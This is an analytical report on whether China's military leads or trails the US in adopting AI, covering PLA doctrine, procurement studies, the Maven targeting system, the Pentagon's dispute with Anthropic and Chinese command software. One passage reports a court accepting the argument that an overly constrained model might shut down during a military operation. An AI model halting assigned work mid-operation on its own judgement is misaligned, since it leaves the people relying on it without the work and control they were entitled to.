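# Is the Chinese military ahead of or behind the US military in adopting AI for warfare?

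## What China means by intelligentized warfare, and how outsiders have rated its progress

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's armed services and answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its leaders expect the next major form of war to be "intelligentized" (智能化战争), with artificial intelligence (AI) used throughout command, sensing, weapons and logistics. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, has much the same goal but uses other names for it. In 2014 it began the "third offset", a strategy of using robotics and AI to make up for China's and Russia's greater numbers (Scharre 2026).

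Analysts have compared the two militaries for about a decade and still disagree on which is ahead. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use different measures. Some count scientific papers, while others judge whether a Chinese headquarters could fight a war with its current software.

### The doctrine and its dates

PLA theorists were already writing about intelligentized warfare when Elsa Kania surveyed their work in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Chinese government took up the term in a defence white paper of July 2019, published in English by China Daily as *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The white paper says that war is evolving faster towards its informatized form and, in a single clause, that intelligentized warfare is "on the horizon", as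 translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. The Chinese phrase, 初现端倪, is closer to "showing its first signs". Analysts at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) read the clause as a hint that Beijing was aware of a new form of war, which seems about right. The white paper also says, more bluntly, that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

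Intelligentization is the last of three stages in the PLA's account of its modernization, according to Jacob Stokes's (2024) testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Mechanization gives forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through networks and shared data. Intelligentization adds AI, so that software takes over some of the sensing, analysing and choosing. Since October 2020, Party texts have called for the "integrated development" of all three at once, rather than one after another. The PLA could therefore buy target-recognition software for units whose radios still cannot share a common picture of the battlefield.

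The official timetable runs as follows:

- **2020:** mechanization "generally" complete, with informatization much improved. China's leader, Xi Jinping, stated this goal at the Party congress of October 2017, and the 2019 white paper repeated it.
- **2027:** the PLA's centenary. The Party's Central Committee added this date in October 2020, together with the call to speed up the integrated development of the three stages.
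- **2035:** modernization of the armed forces "basically" complete.
- **Mid-century:** a "world-class" military.

At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping told the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", but he set no separate date for this. The published goals include no measure of progress, such as a number of AI systems, a share of units, or a test that a headquarters must pass. The goals for 2035 and mid-century cover the whole military, of which AI is only one part. Outsiders therefore have no way to check a claim that the PLA is "on track for 2027" in AI.

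### Systems confrontation

The PLA's theory of how modern wars end helps explain its interest in AI. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for the US research institute RAND, reconstructs that theory from Chinese military writings. Engstrom found that PLA authors now see war as "a clash between opposing operational systems" (quoted in The National Interest's *China’s New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces*), rather than mainly as one army annihilating another.

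An operational system here means the whole network with which a side fights. Joel Wuthnow, in *PLA Systems Attack*, lists its five parts from Engstrom's study: a command system, a firepower strike system, an information confrontation system (electronic and cyber warfare, for the most part), a reconnaissance and intelligence system, and a support system. Engstrom describes four ways in which PLA planners mean to paralyse such a network:

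1. Cut or corrupt the flow of information within it.
2. Degrade its essential functions, such as command or reconnaissance.
3. Break the physical nodes and links that hold its structure together.
4. Upset its timing, so that the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result (the kill chain) come too late or out of order.

An aircraft carrier that receives no target data is, on this view, out of the fight even though it is still afloat.

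AI appeals to planners who think this way because the hard part is working out which link matters at a given moment. US weak points may include satellite links, other communications and supply systems, Stokes told the commission, and finding and targeting them in a moving conflict requires handling information at a speed only computers can match. In its 2022 report on China, the Pentagon described a similar PLA concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which big data and AI find vulnerabilities in the US operational system and joint forces then strike them. Drones also fit the theory, and Kania suggested that the PLA might send coordinated swarms of them to saturate a carrier's defences.

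According to Wuthnow, an enemy loses the will and ability to resist once its system stops working, provided one's own system keeps working. Software that connects a force's sensors, commanders and missiles is itself a node in that system, so the more the PLA relies on it, the more an opponent gains by attacking it. All of this is evidence of what Chinese officers want. An earlier RAND study of Chinese strategy concluded that how far the PLA achieved these aspirations would depend largely on whether it could apply big data and AI to military purposes and combine the results with its existing ideas of joint operations.

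### Five rungs between an idea and a war

To compare two militaries one has to know how far each has taken a given technology. Five rungs will serve:

- **Research.** Scientists publish or patent something, or show it working in a laboratory.
- **Purchase.** The military asks for it or pays for it. A request for proposals, the public notice in which a military describes what it wants and invites bids, proves only that some office wanted the thing. A signed contract proves more.
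- **Trial.** A unit tries it in an exercise or an experiment.
- **Regular service.** Ordinary units use it as a matter of routine. This is what "adoption" properly means.
- **Use in war.** Forces employ it against an enemy. Whether it helped is a further matter.

Neither doctrine nor parades show that the Chinese military has adopted AI. A drone on a truck in Tiananmen Square proves only that at least one was built.

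Arguments based on the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), probably the best-known scoreboard in this field, show most clearly how badly an argument can go wrong when it skips steps. ASPI counts the most-cited 10 per cent of research papers in each of 74 technologies, by country, over a rolling five-year window. The latest update, *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, published in The Strategist on 31 March 2026, puts China ahead in 69 of the 74 for 2021 to 2025. Asia Times reported that in the previous window China led in 66 and the United States in the other eight. One of China's three gains was natural language processing, the field behind large language models.

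ASPI also rates the risk of monopoly in a technology as "high" when one country publishes more than three times as many of these papers as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. China now meets that test in 41 technologies, up from 33. The additions include machine learning, advanced robotics and autonomous systems, which together come close to a list of what intelligentized warfare requires.

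Counts of research papers do not directly measure military capability. ASPI says it measures research effort as an indicator of a country's future level in a technology, not its present one. Kania noted in 2017 that China had been publishing more on deep learning than the United States since 2014, but that more papers did not necessarily mean comparable quality. Scientists also seldom publish secret work, so any count of open papers misses much of what matters most to a military.

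ASPI's own figures on Iran offer evidence both for and against using research rankings to judge military strength. ASPI ranked Iran fourth in the world for high-impact research on drones and swarming in 2011 to 2015, and Iran has since supplied Russia with thousands of drones for the war in Ukraine. In that case the research preceded the weapons by most of a decade. But the same tracker now ranks Iran ahead of the United States in smart materials research, and few people would infer that Iranian forces have the better materials in service. The tally of 69 out of 74 is good evidence about research, but at best a hint about the other four rungs.

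### Western verdicts since 2017

Kania's report influenced much of the later writing on the subject. Readers remember it as a warning because she wrote that China was "no longer in a position of technological inferiority", that it might equal or surpass the United States in AI, and that the US military should treat the PLA as a true peer competitor. Her title refers to the idea, held by some PLA thinkers, that combat could become too fast for human minds to follow. Yet she also wrote that China still lagged in cutting-edge research and was short of AI workers. LinkedIn data from early 2017 showed about 50,000 AI jobs filled in China, against 850,000 in the United States. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI. Her sources were Chinese-language articles, plans and technical publications, and they indicated that the PLA was at the research stage, with signs of military funding behind many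 of the projects. In a 2020 Brookings Institution paper on AI weapons, she focused on a different danger, that the PLA might rush unsafe or untested systems into use.

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, reported that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commissioners based their case on talent, research, chips and China's declared ambitions, so their evidence on the PLA itself was also mostly about research. They were as alarmed by America's slowness as by China's achievements. The commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), has kept to that view. Its *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) argues that allied militaries are not ready for the kind of war seen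 in Ukraine and that their institutions adapt slowly.

The Pentagon reports to Congress on Chinese military power every year. The December 2025 edition called China's buildup "historic", according to *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Tanya Noury, 2025). No 2026 edition had surfaced by early December 2026, but the last one appeared just before Christmas, so its absence means little. The reports' claims about AI are hard to place on the ladder. The drafters do not show the intelligence they draw on, and a reader often cannot tell whether a sentence about Chinese AI describes something in a laboratory, under contract or in use by a brigade. Outsiders also cannot check claims about software against satellite photographs, as they can with claims about warships.

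The Review Commission, before which Stokes testified, has changed its position more visibly. USCC's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) described China as leading in several military technologies, but raised a decisive Chinese lead in AI only as a hypothetical. A year later, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argued that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power its way. That argument concerns the research rung, and it assumes that the country that gets a technology first will also use it best. In November 2026 the commission reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's advanced chips because Chinese ones fell short of its needs, a finding that 吳 (2026) summarised for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*. This finding is more concrete and belongs on the purchase rung, because the evidence included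 procurement records from 2019 to 2025.

Independent specialists had been more cautious about China's progress for some time. In *Overtaking on the Curve* (2023), John Lee wrote that the PLA remained far from revolutionary uses of AI and that most Chinese analysts seemed to agree. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already found many such doubts in the PLA's own journals. Meia Nouwens did not rate the PLA's progress in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025). She wrote that it is not possible to accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces because systematic information is lacking.

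### Did alarm give way to scepticism?

A common account, that Western opinion moved from alarm in 2017 to scepticism by 2025, fits the specialists fairly well, although Kania had included many qualifications. It doesn't fit the official bodies, because the Review Commission was more alarmed in 2023 than this account suggests, and the Pentagon was still describing a historic buildup in the last week of 2025.

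The 2026 assessments fit this pattern even less well, because they disagree. In January, *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars* (Heath 2026) called the PLA's ability to outfight the US military seriously overstated. *China's Military Is Now Leading* (Roggeveen 2026) instead presented China as a leader in military innovation, relying in particular on the September 2025 parade, which was a display and does not demonstrate any stage of adoption. In March, *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026) described a rapid Chinese push to put AI into the armed forces. It had evidence of purchasing to draw on, because the same researchers had just read thousands of PLA requests for proposals for *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026). RAND (2026) published its own review the same month.

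Scharre's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "Losing the War of the Future", followed in June. He had written the preface to Kania's report nine years earlier, when he expected China to be "a major player". Now he saw "essentially technological parity" in AI, with Chinese models a few months behind American ones. His evidence for the US includes use in combat. US forces used AI to prioritise targets and put together strike packages in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield. For China he offers a forecast that the PLA will have access to models with the same capabilities within a few months. Access would not show that the PLA had bought the models, let alone put them into regular service. Scharre's central claim is that the military which first adopts a tool gains more than the country which first invents it. His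 example is Britain, which pioneered the aircraft carrier and then fell behind Japan and the United States in using it. If he is right, we can infer rather little from parity in models about which military is ahead.

Most of the year's sceptics doubted the PLA for reasons other than AI. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan. According to the summary in Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity*, his argument rested on sea power and on generals who do not understand it. In August, a rejoinder in War on the Rocks (2026) grouped the doubters by their reasons, which included the PLA's political character, its lack of combat experience, its purges and the difficulty of an invasion. In November, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found likely wartime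 weaknesses in command, joint operations and the rapid targeting of things the PLA had not planned to hit. They interviewed military operators from six countries and territories who had dealt with the PLA directly, so their evidence concerns forces in service, but not AI in service. They accept that China is putting significant resources into AI, but argue that technology does not translate directly into effectiveness, which is consistent with Scharre's view.

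Jones and colleagues also give the best evidence against the common account that Western opinion had turned sceptical by 2025. They say they examined weaknesses because analyses of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths". Three experienced analysts would hardly have felt the need to correct that focus in November 2026 if opinion had already turned. The change since 2017 has been in the evidence about the PLA, which then showed research and now shows purchases. Outsiders still have little evidence of AI in regular service and none of its use in war, since the PLA last fought a major war in 1979.

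## How the two militaries buy AI

When a unit or institute of the Chinese military (PLA) wants to buy something, it posts a public request for proposals. Companies bid, and a later notice names the winner and, more often than not, the price. No public record shows whether the goods arrived or worked. CSET's three studies of these notices, published since 2021, are the best open evidence on how the PLA buys AI.

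### The 343 contracts of 2020

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, 18,354 of them public. They searched the public contracts for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 hits. They discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning", which left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public contracts.

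They sorted the 343 into seven categories, plus a residue marked "other":

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles (121 contracts)
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (63)
- predictive maintenance and logistics (38)
- information and electronic warfare (29)
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automated target recognition

Most of the orders were small. The 205 with a stated price averaged $240,000 and ranged from a $1,300 alarm detection system to a $3 million platform for managing drone data.

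The best-known number in the study is its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The calculation appears to run like this:

1. Start with China's official defence budget for 2021, $209 billion.
2. Take 41 per cent of it, the share that went on equipment in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. That gives about $86 billion.
3. Take 1.9 per cent of that, the AI share of public contracts. That gives about $1.6 billion.

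The third step is the weak one, because 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts, not of the money, so a contract for ball bearings counts as much as one for a combat drone. If all 343 AI contracts had been of average value, they would have totalled about $82 million over eight months. Getting from there to $1.6 billion a year requires assuming that AI takes the same share of all the spending outsiders cannot see, including spending on warships. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their figure a floor because the largest AI projects are probably classified, which is reasonable, but the figure could still be too high.

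The US military spent more on AI than the Chinese military when unmanned and autonomous systems are counted for both. CSET's summary of the study described Chinese investment as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", but this compares $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China with the $800 million to $1.3 billion that the Pentagon spent on AI in 2020. The Pentagon spent a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems, and over a third of the Chinese contracts were for such vehicles. Including them brings the American total to $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The $2.7 billion figure for China is also not directly comparable, because it is an earlier estimate of the most China might have spent on defence AI research.

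The count of 343 excludes the confidential or secret records, which made up about a quarter of the total. Fedasiuk and colleagues also think the PLA's largest programmes were probably classified or otherwise missing from their collection.

### Who wins the contracts

Most of the AI suppliers in the 2020 sample were private companies founded after 2010. That looks like a success for military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence agenda. A 1978 policy had encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Fusion is also meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and make the state arms companies compete.

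In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They found 3,789 organisations among the bidders and 1,560 among the winners, and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. Of these, 243 were "non-traditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Yet 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence links.

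The two findings fit together because the first counts firms and the second ranks them. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state conglomerate, won 90 contracts. The 243 non-traditional vendors won 764 between them, about three each, and only one, iFlytek Digital, got as far as 20. State firms also won the expensive work:

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
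|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Non-traditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

So the state firms, about an eighth of the repeat winners, took roughly 63 per cent of the disclosed money.

Some of the contrast comes from the counting rule. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, so CETC and its dozens of research institutes appear as a single organisation near the top of the list. If they had counted each institute separately, the list would have included more state-owned organisations, but fewer of them near the top.

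"Non-traditional" is also a loose label. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives backed its new owners. Sichuan Tengden comes closest to the kind of supplier the policy was meant to attract. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone called the TB-001, making it one of the first known firms outside the state sector to supply the PLA with a complete military system. But its founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

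It is unclear whether fusion makes state firms compete. McFaul and colleagues found that non-traditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for and state firms 63 per cent, which they take as evidence against the view that state firms face little competition. This is weak evidence because the notices list only the three best bids, as they acknowledge, and the comparison covers only firms that had already won at least twice, so both groups leave out the usual losers. The study does show that the lower end of the market is busy, with awards rising 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. But all the contracts with a stated price totalled $535.5 million over the two years, a tiny share of Chinese military spending, and state companies are still shielded from competition for major weapons.

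### Requests with short deadlines

Probasco and colleagues instead studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. They translated the documents with a language model, then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals. The PLA wanted software to find ships and submarines, calculate satellite orbits and merge data from several kinds of sensor. None of the requests was for a major weapon, but one was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

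Budgets were mostly small, and contractors often had only three to six months from signing to finish. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is deliberately experimenting, expecting many projects to fail and wanting to find out early which ones. That seems plausible, because the PLA publishes these requests partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. However, many requests are open only to firms that have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newcomers that military-civil fusion is supposed to attract. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

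The study acknowledges that it cannot show whether any request led to a working product or whether a unit adopted one. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests gives about a third, but this is not a reliable success rate because the PLA does not publish every award and cancels or reissues some requests. (The 2020 collection included 2,845 notices that changed or annulled earlier ones.) Other researchers cannot easily check the study's readings of the requests, which are no longer online. The study also withholds references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

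### Where American software waits

A US military office that wants new software has to write a requirement, find money in a budget that the Pentagon begins drafting about two years ahead, and run a competition, which a losing bidder can contest. The software then needs an "authority to operate", a security official's formal decision to let it run on military networks. Approval on one network doesn't automatically carry over to another. A product that changes every month may be several versions out of date by the time it is approved.

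In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the full path from a broad agency announcement (an open call for proposals) to authority to operate "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He said the time needed to choose a vendor had fallen "from months to single-digit days". His office chooses vendors this quickly by using "other transactions", agreements that avoid most of the standard procurement rules, and an online marketplace where a five-minute video satisfies the requirement for competition. He called the security approvals one of the bottlenecks that are "really really hard to get around". Much of the wait therefore now comes after the Pentagon has picked a product.

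Money can also run out after a successful trial. A pilot project depends on temporary funds until it becomes a program of record, with its own continuing line in the budget, and many never do. The project behind Maven, the best-known American military AI system, began in 2017. Even Maven reportedly became a program of record only in March 2026, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026).

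The Trump administration has tried to change most of these steps. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a faster process the default for acquiring software, along with "other transaction" agreements and similar contracts. In April President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products. In November Hegseth replaced the offices that ran single programmes with "portfolio" executives, who can shift effort between related programmes. His AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release and required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

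The 18-month path is much longer than the 30-day target, and users notice the difference. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official told Vincent (2026) that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home did the work of four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, had no programming interface, could not work inside the official's inbox and did not let the official build agents. This is one anonymous account, and another official in the same article was much happier. Still, it shows that a purchase can count as delivered while lacking much of what makes the commercial product useful.

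### The insiders and the new arms firms

The most quoted criticism of how the Pentagon buys technology came from Nicolas Chaillan, who resigned in September 2021 as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. He complained that the Pentagon put officers with no relevant experience in charge of cloud and security projects for millions of users, and that it did not fund the software work its leaders praised. A month later he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years".

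Chaillan knew the Pentagon from working there but had no comparable view of the PLA, so his forecast about China deserves much less weight than his account of the Pentagon. In the month he made the forecast, Fedasiuk and colleagues published their finding that AI accounted for 1.9 per cent of the PLA's public equipment contracts. Chaillan later founded Ask Sage, which sells AI to government agencies. Other officials left the Pentagon more quietly with similar complaints. Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's first chief architect, wrote in 2022 that what the government produced was too often obsolete by the time it arrived.

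Palantir, which sells data software, and Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them, blame such problems on how the government pays contractors. Traditional contractors often work on "cost-plus" terms, under which the government covers their expenses and adds a fee, so a long project can pay better than a short one. The newer firms would rather develop a product with their own money and sell it finished. Anduril argued this in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), as did Palantir's Shyam Sankar in *The Defense Reformation* (2024). In 2016, Palantir sued the Army for planning to develop intelligence software without properly considering products already on the market, and won.

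The point about incentives seems right, but it also serves the interests of Palantir and Anduril, because the reforms that follow from it move money towards them. Critics reply that buying a finished product whose workings belong to the vendor can tie the military to that vendor for years. Moving fast also carries security risks, which can be caught by the security reviews that vendors often complain about. In September 2025 an internal Army memo from one such review rated an early version of a command network from Anduril, Palantir and others "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure. The Army and the companies said they had since dealt with the problems.

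### The break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the supplier of its most advanced AI, over how the military could use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was the first frontier model on classified US networks, which it reached through Palantir and Amazon, and the only one authorised there until early 2026. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human intervention. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

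On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He used an authority that the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The war with Iran began the same month.

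A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that exchanging one model for another is simple. Moving the work built around the model was harder, because Palantir had to take apart the prompts and workflows that engineers had made with Claude for Maven, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. He said that users preferred the newer OpenAI models, though the official in charge of the change would be expected to say so. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. That remark carries more weight because it counts against his own department.

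The courts have disagreed about those merits. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

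Seventeen former national security officials from both parties then asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology lobby CCIA, which has an obvious stake, made a related complaint about uncertainty. In late November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

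Whoever wins the dispute, the Pentagon let one company's product into its targeting software before the two sides had agreed on what the military could do with it. The Pentagon now buys several models at once, which protects it against losing any one of them but doesn't settle who decides the limits on their use. A company that watched the dispute might reasonably hesitate to depend on military work. No similar dispute between the PLA and a Chinese AI supplier has come to light. This may be because Chinese firms comply, or because their refusals are not made public.

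### Is the Chinese system faster?

The Chinese figure of three to six months and the American figure of 18 months are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the buying process. The Chinese deadline runs from when the contract is signed to when the contractor finishes the work, while Stanley's 18 months run from the first announcement to permission to use the software on military networks. The Chinese figure leaves out the weeks or months before signing, as well as any security checks and integration after delivery. Nobody has published figures for how long those steps take.

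The PLA is probably faster at small trials. It places many orders of a few hundred thousand dollars or less, with short deadlines, and can tolerate most of them failing. The US military has partly caught up even here, if Stanley's offices really do choose vendors within days.

There is no evidence of a Chinese advantage in larger purchases. China's major weapons still come from the state conglomerates whose inefficiency military-civil fusion was meant to fix. After the president ordered it, the Pentagon moved nine-tenths of its classified AI work to new suppliers in little more than six months, so the usual 18 months are partly the result of priorities as well as rules. The best sign that Chinese trials lead to wider use would be a second, much bigger order for the same product, but none of the three CSET studies traces one.

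## What each military has in service: command software, language models and drones

The US military has AI-assisted command software in regular service and has used it in a war. For the Chinese military (PLA), the evidence on both such software and language models consists mostly of purchases, displays and suppliers' claims. China looks strongest in drones, because its industry can build far more of them than US industry can, but neither side has shown that ordinary units can use a large autonomous swarm.

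### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven began as software for searching drone footage of the Middle East for militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into a decision support system, which gathers and analyses data and suggests options to a commander. During the war with Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the reporter Katrina Manson compared the result to "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots that carry details such as coordinates, elevation and whether something is friend or foe.

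A commander can ask Maven for targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of importance. Maven suggests the best-placed unit, the munitions and the approach for a strike, and the commander chooses on the screen. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders used to need eight or nine separate systems for all this.

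Most of these steps are much older than Maven. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) sets out the usual sequence:

1. A commander produces options for a particular situation.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, with a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A specialist matches each target with a weapon.
4. A lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision.
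5. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for aircraft.

Maven merges or speeds up several of these steps, but people still select every target. Only some of its parts use AI. Anthropic's Claude seems to have coordinated Maven's other parts, while separate models identified objects in images. Forecast International concludes that Maven could work without Claude, though operators would have to do more by hand, and says its account is partly speculative. Klare describes a larger role for Claude in drawing up and ranking target lists.

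### What the count of 13,000 targets leaves out

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). That is only about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's three million personnel, but Defense One reported that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it for intelligence and operations. Maven is therefore in regular service, and it reached the last stage of adoption, use in war, during the Iran war.

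Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The total matches a White House accounting from April and is good evidence that Maven can handle a large campaign. It does not show how many of the targets Maven found, how many US forces would have struck without it, or how many were the right targets.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed it as part of the base. The New York Times found that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, so the data was about ten years out of date.

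Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told the Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Both versions trace the error to the old data, and a slower process could also have missed it. But a faster process leaves people less time to notice such an error. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House warned that human approval could become "a mere formality". According to RTÉ, supporters of military AI reply that the systems hold data that investigators can audit afterwards.

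The strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran are also a poor guide to how well Maven would work against China. Maven depends on data links and servers, which the PLA would try to jam, corrupt or destroy under its theory of systems confrontation.

Pentagon officials have pointed out some limits. Stanley said the military was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting them to supply, and the war exposed the lack of a good 90-day picture of munitions stocks. James Mazol, a senior research official, told the same conference that secure computing power was one of the biggest shortages, because the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

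### Chinese command software

The best evidence from an actual PLA unit is a description of a naval data team in the official newspaper PLA Daily. The team collects and organises data for missions, compares ways of deploying forces against different threats, and helps develop training simulations, according to the South China Morning Post. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, said the system helps commanders make decisions during operations and review those operations afterwards. So at least one naval unit has some decision support, but the description would fit conventional statistics as well as AI.

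In August 2026 the PLA unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes, as Semafor reported in *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). The system seems similar to part of what Maven does. No public evidence shows which units, if any, have this system or the command software, described by Defense One (2025), that the state arms maker Norinco exhibited at the Zhuhai air show in 2024.

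DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. According to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a PLA theatre command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport, and a joint operations centre used it to cut the total time for threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. Nobody can assess real damage until a weapon has landed, so the eight seconds must refer to computing time or a simulation. The ammunition claim is more believable because the task is mundane, but both claims appear to come from DataExa, which sells the model.

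Researchers at Xi'an Technological University made the even less convincing claim that their system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This implies that the planners would assess a scenario every 17 seconds. Reuters could not verify the result, which is at most evidence of research.

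The requests studied by Probasco and colleagues show that the PLA wants decision support systems. Officially, it also wants people to stay in charge of them. PLA Daily published 153 articles in 2025 that asserted the human commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, up from 45 in 2018, according to a count in War on the Rocks. The public record lacks a Chinese equivalent of Maven's user numbers, or an account of a headquarters running a campaign with such software. Secrecy may explain some of this gap, since Pentagon officials promote Maven at conferences and the PLA has little reason to do the same. The public evidence points to purchasing and some trials, and the naval team may be a case of regular service.

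### Language models in the office and in tenders

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. Mazol said in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the second Trump administration. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million of them used it "pretty much every day".

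At almost the same time, the Pentagon's AI chief gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because the number of people who used the portal in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

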